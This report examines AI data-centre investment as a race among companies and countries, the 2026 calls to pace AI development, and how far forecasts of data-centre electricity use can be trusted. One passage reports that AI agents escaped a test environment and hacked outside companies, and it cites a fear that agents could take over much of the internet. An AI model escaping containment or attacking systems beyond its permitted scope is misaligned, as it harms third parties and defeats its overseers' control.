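On 23 July 2024, an analyst at Barclays asked Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Alphabet, whether the cloud industry was going from too little AI hardware to too much. Pichai replied that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. According to The Stack, he added that any surplus would still be "widely useful for us". Alphabet can use spare computers for search or YouTube, which a company that only rents out AI chips cannot do. Axios (2024) reported that Alphabet's shares fell 5% the next day. The company was then on course for more than $49 billion in capital expenditure that year, and its plan for 2026 is about four times as large.

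In September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said it was "quite possible" that AI was a bubble, Molla reported in *Zuckerberg*, an article for the news site Sherwood. He said that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate", but he believed the risk was "higher on the other side", that of spending too little. That loss would be about a third of the at least $600 billion Meta had recently committed to the United States through 2028. Fortune (2025) points out that the $600 billion also covers ordinary business costs such as new staff, so the loss would be a larger share of the spending on data centres.

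Suppose a company can spend $200 billion on capacity that will be useless unless AI advances very quickly. If its executives see a 50% chance of such rapid progress, the spending breaks even when being unprepared would cost the company $400 billion. If they see a 10% chance, it breaks even at $2 trillion. The logic is sound, but nobody can check an estimate of that loss, and a large enough estimate would justify almost any budget.

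By the summer of 2026, Pichai could point to growing sales to customers. In *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026), he reported that Alphabet's revenue had grown 24% in a year and its cloud revenue 82%. Growth like this is a much better reason to build than fear of being left behind, but it is still partly tied to the AI race because some of those customers are AI developers spending investors' money.

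### A game with two builders

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, shows how companies' own reasoning can lead them to overbuild. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to build a huge data centre before knowing what the other will do. If both wait, each earns 3 units of profit. If only one builds, it earns 5 and takes so many customers that the other loses 2. If both build, they share the customers and each earns 1.

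Building is the better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival waits, a company earns 5 by building and 3 by waiting. If the rival builds, the company earns 1 by building and loses 2 by waiting. So both companies build and earn 1 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to AI developers.

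The first column of figures below shows this game, and the other two change one number at a time.

| | Original game | A glut hurts both | A glut hurts both, and losing is ruinous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| One builds alone | 5 for the builder, −2 for the other | 5 for the builder, −2 for the other | 5 for the builder, −10 for the other |
| Both build | 1 each | −3 each | −3 each |
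| Best choice if the rival waits | Build | Build | Build |
| Best choice if the rival builds | Build | Wait | Build |

If a glut would cost each company 3, building is no longer always best. A company that is sure its rival will build does better to hold back and lose 2. But each would rather be the one that builds, so each has a reason to convince the other that it will build no matter what. Announcing an enormous spending plan is one way to do that. A company that can't tell what its rival will do does better to build only if it thinks the chance that the rival will build is below two-thirds. If each company wrongly expects the other to hold back, both build and both lose 3.

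Now suppose both companies believe that whoever builds first will gain a decisive lead, so that standing aside would cost 10. Building is again the better choice in every case, and both companies build even though they expect to lose money. Chip prices and demand for computing are the same as before, and only the companies' belief about the cost of standing aside has changed. If that belief is wrong and standing aside would have cost 2, it has led each company to make the worse choice.

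Unlike these two, real companies see one another's plans every quarter, which makes restraint easier because a company that abandons it can expect the others to respond. In the original game, a company that builds alone gains an extra 2 now but loses 2 in every later round if its rival then builds too. Restraint can therefore last if companies value each round at least half as much as the one before. A belief in a decisive lead also weakens this deterrent, because a company that expects losing to finish it can't count on later rounds. Restraint is also harder with many companies than with two.

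There might also be enough demand for everyone. If both companies earned 4 by building, they would face no dilemma and have no reason to regret the spending. Late deliveries and good rental prices for older chips suggest that there was no general glut by the end of 2026. But companies are building for demand in 2028 and beyond, and a shortage in 2026 does little to guarantee that demand.

### What races for a prize cost

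Economists first studied this problem in races for patents, where the winner takes the whole reward. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), Glenn Loury showed that competing firms tend to spend more on research than is best for society. Each firm considers how its spending improves its own chance of winning but ignores how it reduces its rivals' chances.

In a simpler model, which the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980, each company's chance of winning a prize equals its share of total spending. If the prize were worth $400 billion, two companies would each spend $100 billion. If both cut their spending to $50 billion, each would save $50 billion and still have an even chance of winning, but either could then gain by spending more. Five companies would each spend $64 billion, for a total of $320 billion, or 80% of the prize.

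In this model, companies spend in proportion to the prize, so if they come to believe the prize is twice as large, they will spend twice as much. Claims about the size of the market therefore directly affect budgets. Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was advertising a possible market of $30 trillion as it prepared to sell shares. But the model exaggerates the waste, because a losing bid for a patent may leave the bidder with nothing, whereas a company that comes second in AI still has data centres it can use or rent out.

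How fiercely companies race also depends on whether a laggard can catch up. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), by Drew Fudenberg and colleagues, found that even a small lead can make rivals give up, unless they can leapfrog the leader, in which case they keep competing. The AI industry looks more like the second case. OpenAI had almost no competition after ChatGPT's release, but by September 2026 Karpf thought Anthropic was winning. Such reversals help explain why nobody drops out, but they are also evidence against the claim that an early lead will be decisive.

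### Building early as an option

Some of the spending makes sense even without a race. A company that builds early may be buying an option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to do something later.

Suppose land, a building and a power connection cost $10 billion today, and filling the building with chips in two years will cost another $40 billion. The finished data centre will be worth $70 billion if demand is strong and $20 billion if it is weak, and the two outcomes are equally likely. A company that commits the full $50 billion now can expect to get back $45 billion on average, a loss of $5 billion. If it instead spends $10 billion now and buys the chips only if demand proves strong, it has an even chance of making $30 billion after paying for the chips. That is worth $15 billion on average, which leaves the company $5 billion ahead after the initial spending. Half the time it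 will still end up with an empty building, which critics may well call a waste.

The same theory also gives companies a reason to wait. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck stress that a company making an irreversible investment loses the valuable chance to learn more first. Buying land and power connections early gives a company the option to expand later, but filling the building with chips uses up that option. Because chips make up so much of the cost of AI data centres, the option argument explains only part of the spending.

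Competition makes waiting less attractive. In *The Strategic Exercise of Options* (1996), Steven Grenadier showed that property developers can build sooner when they fear a rival will build first. In some conditions they all build at once while demand is falling. Each developer in his model is acting sensibly, though outsiders tend to call this behavior irrational. Railway promoters also built competing lines partly to keep rivals out.

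Hyperscalers can use such options more easily than the companies that depend on them. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, says in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) that if AI progress slowed, Microsoft, Amazon and Google could simply stop building and "digest what they have". Their revenue could keep growing while their capital expenditure fell, as happened at Amazon when it cut back on warehouses after the pandemic. This argument fits companies with large profits from other businesses, but a developer that has committed to buying computing for years ahead has fewer options, and its lenders may force it to stop before it chooses to.

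### The race with China

Rivalry between the United States and China also gives companies an argument for building, because falling behind a rival country sounds much worse than losing customers. The US government has accepted versions of this argument from both parties. Concern about China helped win support for the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided $39 billion in grants for chip manufacturing. In an October 2025 letter, OpenAI asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers, and contrasted America's slow growth in power supply with China's.

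The Trump administration has used the same rivalry to argue against regulation. Its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025, subtitled *Winning the Race*, promised to remove "onerous" rules and to steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome ones. If losing to China would be a disaster, even a short delay for safety tests can look too risky. As in the game with two builders, this argument depends on a very large loss that nobody has measured.

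Anthropic and Nvidia both invoke America's lead in the national rivalry over AI, but each supports the policy that suits its business. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to keep advanced chips out of China. In January 2026 he argued that China was several years behind in producing such chips in quantity and that America should not give China's AI industry "a giant boost" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Nvidia, which would like to sell chips to China, has argued that export controls encourage the country to develop its own.

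If China really is years behind, the United States also has some room to slow down. But Axios reported in July that American developers and policymakers feared losing their lead because Chinese models with downloadable weights were closing the gap. Both claims may be true, since China can be behind in chips and close in models. Delay is riskier for the United States if the gap is small, though, and people arguing for more building tend to stress that the gap is closing.

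It is also unclear how much of the spending affects the contest between the United States and China. A data centre that improves Meta's advertising adds to American computing capacity and could serve other purposes in an emergency, but Meta would have commercial reasons to build it even if China had no AI industry. Anyone arguing for subsidies has to show that companies would build too little without them, which is hard to reconcile with spending of more than $700 billion a year.

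### The calls to slow down in 2026

In 2026, people in the AI race began asking governments to help them slow it. In June, Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause. On 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, said each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

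The statement asked for less than many headlines implied. It sought American help in developing tools to slow AI down if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed with White House officials the "need" to pace development.

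On 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the growth of AI's capabilities. First, AI had become much better at helping to build its own successors, so safety work might not keep up. Second, in July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

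Amodei's plan had three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei wanted the second to apply to the whole industry and noted that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. An agreement among rivals to hold back a product can look like a cartel, and *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for developers to stop work together when a model shows dangerous abilities, identifies competition law as a particular obstacle.

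The same day, Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call to slow AI development, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). But neither President Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act, PBS News reported in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how quickly AI systems could be used to build better ones. Under the proposal, developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). Amodei still opposed a complete pause, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. By early December, leaders of OpenAI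 and Google DeepMind had joined him in asking for strict limits (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026).

### How investors reacted

Markets reopened on Monday 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay. Nvidia closed down 3.3%, AMD 4% and Micron about 5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). The falls had begun in Asia, where SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, lost 10% and the memory maker SK Hynix lost more than 6%, according to 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026).

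Several of the companies that buy the chips did better that morning. Alphabet rose almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, though Amazon fell 1.6%. This roughly fits the original game, in which each builder would keep more of its cash if they all held back, while their suppliers would lose orders. Roytburg also quotes another explanation from the analyst Dan Ives, who thought a slowdown at OpenAI and Anthropic would give Meta and others time to catch up.

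One morning's prices are weak evidence for either view. Oil had risen above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds had reached 5% and traders expected another rise in interest rates, all of which could also have affected prices. Luria doubted that a slowdown was happening at all, because no developer had announced that it would stop training models. He thought developers would slow down together or not at all.

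### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his "AI czar", called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which is when an industry gets the government to write rules in its favor. In September, Sacks had already told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to and to stop asking for anything in return. He would rather rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the damage they cause, than have officials approve new models (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

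The charge has some merit. If the proposed tests and audits cost $50 million a year, they would take about 0.125% of Anthropic's annual sales of about $40 billion, but half the revenue of a new competitor with sales of $100 million. Limits on the speed of progress could also protect companies that are already ahead, and Karpf points out that Amodei made his proposal while his company was ahead of its competitors and preparing to list its shares. In the game, an agreement to wait triples each company's profit from 1 to 3, so companies would have a good reason to want one even if AI were perfectly safe.

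Altman and Musk's support for the plan counts against the narrowest version of the charge, that it simply fixes Anthropic's lead in place, because Anthropic's rivals ought to have opposed such a plan. But all three companies are large and well funded, so they might still share an interest in keeping newcomers out. This economic case for suspecting capture doesn't depend on another claim reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). Sacks suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose departure in September intensified the debate.

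The game's main lesson is that a company does worst when it waits while its rival builds. Sacks overlooks this in advising companies to slow down alone. A company that waits can also lose customers to a competitor that may be less careful. Companies can still take smaller steps alone. OpenAI interrupted its model training after the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic let in outside evaluators without waiting for a law. These steps put a company at some disadvantage, but much less than giving up a lead would.

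Liability would not require rivals to agree, because it makes recklessness more expensive for each company separately. It works best when a court can identify who caused the harm and the company can afford to pay. Amodei fears that a runaway group of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which could bankrupt many developers before they had compensated everyone.

The calls had little visible effect on construction. Six weeks after Amodei's September essay, the 2026 spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had hardly changed since July. Even a binding agreement on pace might not change spending much, because Amodei's plan would let companies continue to train models, and they could use the same data centres to serve customers with the models they already have.

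## How much electricity will AI data centres use, and how far can the forecasts be trusted?

Hyperscalers' planned spending will produce working AI only if there is enough electricity to run it. Electricity forecasts have become part of the debate over whether AI is a bubble, because a company that requests a gigawatt of power appears to expect enough customers to keep a gigawatt of computers busy. But developers have requested far more power than energy forecasters expect data centres to use, and they will probably leave much of what they have proposed unbuilt.

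### How much data centres use

The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's April 2026 report on energy and AI. The agency expected them to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or about 3% of world electricity demand. Terawatt-hours measure energy, and gigawatts measure the rate at which it is used. A constant draw of one gigawatt uses 8.76 terawatt-hours in a year, so data centres drew about 55 gigawatts on average in 2025.

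These totals include data centres that store photographs, run payrolls or stream films. Electricity use at AI-focused sites rose by 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centres and 3% for total electricity demand, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030.

Both forecasts imply slower growth than in 2025. Going from 485 to 950 terawatt-hours in five years requires growth of about 14% a year, and tripling requires about 25%. If consumption at all data centres kept growing at its 2025 rate of 17%, it would reach about 1,060 terawatt-hours in 2030.

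Data centres would add only modestly to global electricity demand. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports that the IEA expects total consumption to rise from 28,200 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 33,600 in 2030. Data centres would account for about 9% of that increase, and industry, electric vehicles and air conditioning for much of the rest. The difficulty is that data centres cluster together. *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (Lovins, 2025) notes that they reportedly used a quarter of Virginia's electricity in 2023.

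### Energy per task, number of tasks and the mix

AI's demand for electricity depends on how much energy each task takes, how many tasks people run, and how many of those tasks are energy-intensive. All three are changing quickly.

The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA. A simple text query now typically uses less electricity than a television does in the same time. Replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of what data centres already use.

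But generating video, working through a problem in many steps or acting as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple answer. The table shows how electricity use would rise from 4 terawatt-hours a year if some searches were replaced with tasks that each use 1,000 times as much energy as a search.

| Share of tasks that are heavy | Electricity used in a year, in terawatt-hours |
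|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| 1% | 44 |
| 10% | 404 |

Each row has the same number of tasks, but those in the last row use almost as much electricity as all the world's data centres did in 2025. A tenfold gain in efficiency would cut that to about 40 TWh, unless cheaper tasks led people to run ten times as many. A chatbot's answer can therefore use a trivial amount of electricity even if AI as a whole is straining the grid.

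Electricity use at AI-focused sites rose by half in 2025. If efficiency did improve tenfold across all AI work that year, the amount of work must have grown about fifteenfold. The large developers reported that their active users had tripled, so the average user would have needed about five times as much work from the models, which is plausible now that many people use agents. Lovins puts the yearly gain in efficiency nearer to fourfold, in which case the work grew only about sixfold. Nobody outside the companies can say which estimate is closer, because there are no comprehensive statistics on AI use.

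The IEA partly avoids having to predict how many tasks people will give AI by counting servers instead. *Energy demand from AI*, part of the IEA's 2025 study, relies mainly on the industry's projections of server shipments over the next few years, adjusted for demand and shortages. This is more reliable than guessing how many videos people will generate in 2030. But it also builds some of the industry's optimism into the forecast, because servers that companies have ordered count towards it whether or not customers use them.

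### What the increase means in gigawatts

Developers announce projects in gigawatts, while the forecast is in terawatt-hours a year. An increase of 465 terawatt-hours a year equals about 53 gigawatts of continuous use. If the new data centres run at 80% of their capacity on average, they need about 66 gigawatts of capacity.

The 66-gigawatt estimate depends heavily on the assumed average load of 80%. At 50%, the same electricity would require 106 gigawatts of capacity. *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that the IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, forecasts 120 gigawatts of new data centre capacity by the end of the decade and consumption of about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030. If both figures count from 2025, the additional capacity would run at about half load. That is plausible, because operators keep some capacity in reserve and fill new buildings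 gradually. Forecasters can therefore reasonably describe the same growth as 66 gigawatts or as more than 100, depending on the load they assume.

### Why developers have asked for so much more

Requests for power far exceed even 120 gigawatts. A Reuters review in September 2026, carried in BNN Bloomberg's *Texas’ halt on powering data centres reflects U.S. reckoning over ‘ghost’ demand* (2026), found that very large users, mostly data centres, had asked for more than 700 gigawatts in parts of the American Midwest, Mid-Atlantic and South. That was over ten times what all American data centres were using. In 2025 the IEA expected American data centres to use about 240 terawatt-hours a year more in 2030 than in 2024. That increase would require about 34 gigawatts of capacity at 80% load or 55 at 50%, so the requests are 13 to 20 times as large.

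Britain has a similar excess. According to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*, 140 proposed schemes could together need 50 gigawatts, 5 gigawatts more than Britain's peak demand. In 2025 the IEA forecast that data centres across Europe would use just over 45 terawatt-hours a year more by 2030, which would require 6 to 10 gigawatts of new capacity. Some of the British schemes would open after 2030, but it's hard to believe that Britain will need at least five times as much new capacity as the IEA expected for all of Europe.

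One cause is duplication. A grid connection request is an application to draw a stated amount of power, and it does not oblige the applicant to build anything. A developer who wants one 500-megawatt data centre might apply to four utilities and build wherever it can connect first, so its applications would total 2,000 megawatts. The energy consultant Stephen Bessasparis calls this practice "queue shopping" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*. Each application may be genuine, but the utility that receives it cannot easily tell that the other three exist.

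Developers also ask for larger connections than they need at first. Extending a connection later can take years, so they reserve enough power for the largest site they might want and add servers gradually. The IEA says this oversizing is common and makes a data centre's true peak demand hard to predict.

Some landowners and small developers apply for a grid connection in the hope of selling the site to a hyperscaler, because land with an approved connection is worth more. Many have neither the money nor the experience to build a data centre.

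Utilities have a financial reason to accept high forecasts of demand. American regulators usually let a utility earn a return on the money its shareholders put into power plants and lines. With an allowed return of 10%, an extra $1 billion of shareholders' money brings in $100 million a year, but only if the utility can persuade the regulator that customers will need the plant. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) lists this profit model among the obstacles to screening out speculative projects. State governments also add to the demand by subsidising data centres. Lovins counted 36 states that did so, which encourages developers to make states compete for their projects.

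### What happens when a request costs money

Utilities can gauge how many applicants for grid connections are serious by charging them. In 2025 AEP Ohio imposed stricter requirements on data centres that wanted to connect, and its queue shrank from 30 gigawatts to 13. Other large utilities have cut their forecasts after asking for payment upfront.

Some of the applicants behind Ohio's missing 17 gigawatts may have had real plans but too little cash, and others may have moved to a state with easier terms. If the same proportion dropped out everywhere, the 700 gigawatts of American requests would shrink to about 300, still more than five times what the IEA's forecast implies. A deposit removes the least serious applicants, but those who pay it can still cancel later.

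In Texas, requests from data centres and other large users to connect to the grid grew from about 48 gigawatts in 2023 to more than 474 in 2026, over five times the highest demand the grid had met by August 2023. In March, the chairman of the state's utility commission said it was hard to know what to build "when you don't know what is real". On 3 August 2026 the governor, Greg Abbott, halted new data centre connections until officials had audited the queue, and the grid operator postponed its first group review of applications, as Walton (2026) reported in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*.

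The halt during the audit could cost projects up to $15 billion, according to an estimate by the research firm BloombergNEF reported in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026). The 49.8 gigawatts that could be delayed are only about a tenth of the queue, but some of the developers affected have already spent money and now have to wait while officials investigate other projects.

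Developers who can't get a grid connection quickly have tried to avoid the grid by burning gas on site. The IEA used satellite images to check American projects of this kind and found that about a fifth had begun clearing land or building. Most of the announced capacity was still only planned in early 2026, though it may still be built, since developers need time to obtain permits and turbines. The agency expects 15–27 gigawatts of on-site gas to be powering data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

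### Announced gigawatts as a signal to investors

A company that announces a 5-gigawatt campus is also telling investors how much business it expects. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the IEA's November outlook involves about $4 trillion of spending on data centres by 2030. Spread over 120 gigawatts, that is roughly $33 billion per gigawatt, so a 5-gigawatt campus suggests about $165 billion of orders for builders, chip makers and power suppliers. Investors in those businesses can include the expected orders in their valuations long before anyone has signed a contract.

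The announcement can also help the company raise the money, because lenders are more likely to back a developer that has secured scarce power. It may also deter rivals from building nearby. But it is weak evidence that the company will build, because applying for a connection costs very little compared with building a data centre, and even a company with no customers can request many gigawatts.

Conditional contracts have some of the same weakness. The IEA reports that such agreements between data centre operators and developers of small nuclear reactors rose from 25 to 45 gigawatts. A deal lets the reactor company show its investors a famous customer and lets the data centre operator show a plan for clean power. Either may be sincere, but the deal becomes binding only if its conditions are met, and a reactor that is late or too expensive may never supply any electricity.

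Investors seem to distinguish between energy companies. The IEA compared their share prices with those of AI companies after ChatGPT's release and found no general benefit to the energy sector, which is too large for data centres to make much difference. Shares in makers of gas turbines and electrical equipment, some nuclear companies and some energy start-ups became more closely linked to AI. These businesses stand to gain or lose the most, depending on whether developers build what they have announced or the requests turn out to be duplicates.

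Construction is much better evidence than an announcement. The IEA has been using satellites to track 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of about 50 gigawatts. That happens to match the total for Britain's 140 proposals, but these sites are spread around the world and have visible building work. Running at 80% load, they would use about 350 terawatt-hours a year, three-quarters of the increase that the IEA forecast in April. Not all of that would count towards the increase, because some sites were already running in 2025 and others may not be finished by 2030. Still, most of the forecast growth could come from sites where construction is already visible. 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026) reports that capacity had grown tenfold in two years.

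### The forecast that computers would use half of America's electricity

Sceptics have a good precedent for doubting such forecasts. *Dig more coal—the PCs are coming*, an article by Peter Huber and Mark Mills in *Forbes* on 31 May 1999, predicted that computers and the internet would come to use half of America's electricity. Lovins, who argued with Mills about it at the time, recalls the coal industry giving 2020 as the date. Mills had set out the supporting calculations in a report for the Greening Earth Society, a group backed by the coal industry.

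Jonathan Koomey, then at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, spent several years refuting these claims with his colleagues. Koomey's *Wild claims about electricity used by computers that just won't die* lists the exchanges. The laboratory published its first criticisms in December 1999. Mills repeated the claims to Congress in February 2000, and Koomey answered his testimony point by point that August. In September, Huber and Mills wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that the network behind a wireless handheld organiser used as much electricity as a refrigerator. Koomey and others refuted that claim in 2004 with help from Palm, which made the organisers.

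The most important reply was a count of the equipment, published in 2002. Koomey and his colleagues multiplied the number of computers, printers, servers and network devices by the power each drew and the hours it ran. Errors in such a calculation can be large. If 100 million computers each draw 100 watts for 3,000 hours a year, they use 30 terawatt-hours. Assuming 1,000 watts instead gives 300, nearly a tenth of American electricity consumption at the time. The study found that office and network equipment used only about 2% of the country's electricity. A separate study by the consultancy Arthur D. Little for the Department of Energy supported this estimate.

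The energy analyst Joe Romm tested Mills's claim by looking at the whole American economy instead of counting machines. If the internet had been using as much electricity as Mills thought, the economy should have needed more electricity for each dollar of output after the internet spread, but it needed less.

Lovins writes that senior officials believed the false forecast and that companies built hundreds of unneeded power plants, at great cost to investors. He probably blames the forecast too much, because deregulation of electricity markets also encouraged companies to build. But the belief that computers would need the power made new plants easier to justify, much as exaggerated claims about internet traffic made it easier to justify laying cable.

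Data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, according to *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts* (Koomey, 2026). That figure excludes home and office computers, but even with them the total was far below half of the country's electricity use. Koomey and his co-authors warn regulators that people have overestimated the energy used by information technology for decades, and that duplicate requests for power may be inflating forecasts again.

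### Why today's forecasts deserve more trust

Huber and Mills were wrong about how much electricity computers were already using, as well as about the future. Estimates of current use are more reliable now. The same report by Koomey puts data centres' share of American electricity at about 2% in 2020, so it had more than doubled by 2023. Worldwide, their consumption rose from about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 485 in 2025, and this increase accounted for roughly 8–9% of the growth in all electricity use. Lovins had put their share of the growth in 2024 at about 5%. His statement in May 2025 that AI's effect on American demand was barely distinguishable from normal variation was a fair reading of the data at the time, but another year of fast growth has made it harder to defend.

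The United States has no complete inventory of data centres, many utilities didn't track them separately until recently, and the IEA acknowledges substantial uncertainty about how much electricity data centres now use. But an error of a few tens of terawatt-hours is minor compared with mistaking a 2% share of electricity use for a much larger one.

The IEA's forecast for 2030 has also been steady.

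| IEA publication | Most recent year's use, in terawatt-hours | Forecast for 2030, in terawatt-hours |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 415 (in 2024) | 945 |
| April 2026 | 485 (in 2025) | 950 |
| November 2026 | not listed here | about 1,000 |

*The IEA Weighs in* calls the increase of 5 terawatt-hours between the first two forecasts trivial. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, gives the November figure, which is about 5% higher than April's. Over the same period, hyperscalers' spending and the queues for grid connections increased greatly. If the IEA had simply added up announcements, its forecast would have risen sharply too.

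The IEA held its forecast down mainly because of shortages. Transformers, gas turbines and grid connections are all scarce, and in April the agency expected the shortage of fast memory chips to last at least until the end of 2027. Even a company with unlimited money would have to wait for them. These shortages make a very high figure for 2030 unlikely, but the figure could still be low. Data centres now depend on outside funding, and the agency warns that their growth will be sensitive to investors' mood.

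The three forecasts are consistent but could all be wrong. They come from the same agency, so they do not confirm one another as independent studies would. Other forecasters have reached very different answers. Lovins cites a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey in which data centres' power demand grows by 441% between 2023 and 2030, to more than five times its 2023 level.

The range of forecasts becomes very wide after 2030. In the high case of the IEA's 2025 study, data centres use more than 1,700 terawatt-hours in 2035. In the low case, with slower adoption of AI and delays in building, their use levels off at about 700. If hardware and software become more efficient than expected, the figure is about 970. A power station that opens in 2030 has to earn money for decades, so its owner depends on the least certain part of the forecast.

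About 1,000 terawatt-hours is a reasonable working assumption for data centres' global electricity use in 2030, but that figure is much less useful to a particular utility. In the earlier example, the developer who applies to four utilities will almost certainly build one 500-megawatt data centre. A global forecaster can count it with confidence, but each utility has only about a one-in-four chance of getting it and must still decide whether to build a power plant.

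### Who pays if the demand doesn't come?

A data centre takes two or three years to build. According to Bessasparis, a large gas plant takes about four years, and an average overhead transmission line takes more than ten. Utilities therefore must commit money before they know which data centres will be built, and they usually recover it from customers over several decades.

A utility might build a power plant and lines for a new data centre at a cost of $300 million a year, but the data centre ends up half the expected size and pays half the cost. If the utility's million households have to cover the other $150 million, each pays $150 a year for equipment it doesn't need. A "take-or-pay" contract reduces this risk by making the data centre pay for most of the power it reserved, even if it doesn't use it. With a minimum payment of 80%, each household would pay $60 a year.

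Such contracts work only if the customer can pay. A hyperscaler probably can, but a small developer may have no assets beyond the project, and its promise is worth little if it goes bankrupt. Lovins would require developers to back their promises with bonds or insurance. Insurers would charge more to cover doubtful projects, so regulators could use the premiums as an outside judgement of how likely each project was to succeed. Lovins has long campaigned for renewable energy and efficiency and against new fossil-fuel and nuclear plants, so he has reasons to emphasise the danger of overbuilding. But credit-rating agencies, which have no such cause, also warned in 2024 that demand could fall well short of what data centres had announced, and that utilities could suffer as a result.

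High forecasts can raise customers' electricity bills even if neither the data centres nor the power plants to supply them are built. In some American regions, including Ohio's, grid operators pay power stations in advance to be available to meet expected demand. When forecasts rise, the operators buy more of this capacity, often at a higher price. Canary Media's *Questionable data center forecasts are driving up Ohio power bills* reports critics' complaints that ambitious data centre plans are putting pressure on bills in this way.

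Data centres can raise or lower other customers' electricity bills. The IEA argues that where a region has spare capacity in its power plants and lines, a large, steady customer can lower everyone else's bills by sharing the fixed costs. The effect depends on how much spare capacity there is and how regulators divide the cost of anything new. Lovins cites a study that found household bills in Virginia, where spare capacity is short, could rise by $14–37 a month by 2040, before inflation.

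The worst American precedent for overestimating electricity demand comes from the Pacific Northwest. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, forecasters there saw that demand had grown by 7% a year for two decades, a rate that doubles it about every ten years, so they predicted serious shortages by the 1980s. The Washington Public Power Supply System, a public agency, borrowed heavily to start building five nuclear plants. The energy crises of the 1970s then broke the trend, and the agency finished only one of the plants.

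In July 1983 the Washington Public Power Supply System announced that it could not repay $2.25 billion of bonds, the largest municipal bond default in the United States up to that time. The bonds, which many people had bought for their retirement, lost nearly 90% of their value. More than 40 years later, some customers in the region are still paying for the unfinished reactors through their electricity bills.

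The forecasters in Washington had 20 years of measured growth to go on, much more than anyone has for AI, and wrongly assumed it would continue. Today's measured growth is good evidence that AI data centres are using the electricity, but it doesn't guarantee that they'll use twice as much in 2030. Utilities can't just assume the lowest forecast either. In August 2020, a heatwave pushed California's demand above what planners had allowed for, and nearly half a million people lost power over two days.

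On-site gas moves more of the risk from households to the companies that buy the turbines. Worldwide orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and in May of that year Lovins wrote that manufacturers had sold out for more than six years. The IEA calculates that a data centre without a grid connection must install 30–70% more generating capacity than it uses, in case some generators fail. If its AI customers disappear, the owner may have no power line for selling the electricity to anyone else. The owner could sell the turbines, but other owners would probably be selling theirs at the same time.

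### Local opposition

People who live near proposed data centres have reasons to object even if the forecasts are right. They worry about bills, water, noise, land and pollution, and a completed data centre often provides fewer permanent jobs than its backers promised. In its November outlook, the IEA projects that carbon emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030, mostly because gas and coal plants will supply much of the extra power. On the agency's April figures, data centres would still cause only about 2% of the electricity industry's emissions in 2035, but people living next to new gas plants would be exposed to local pollution.

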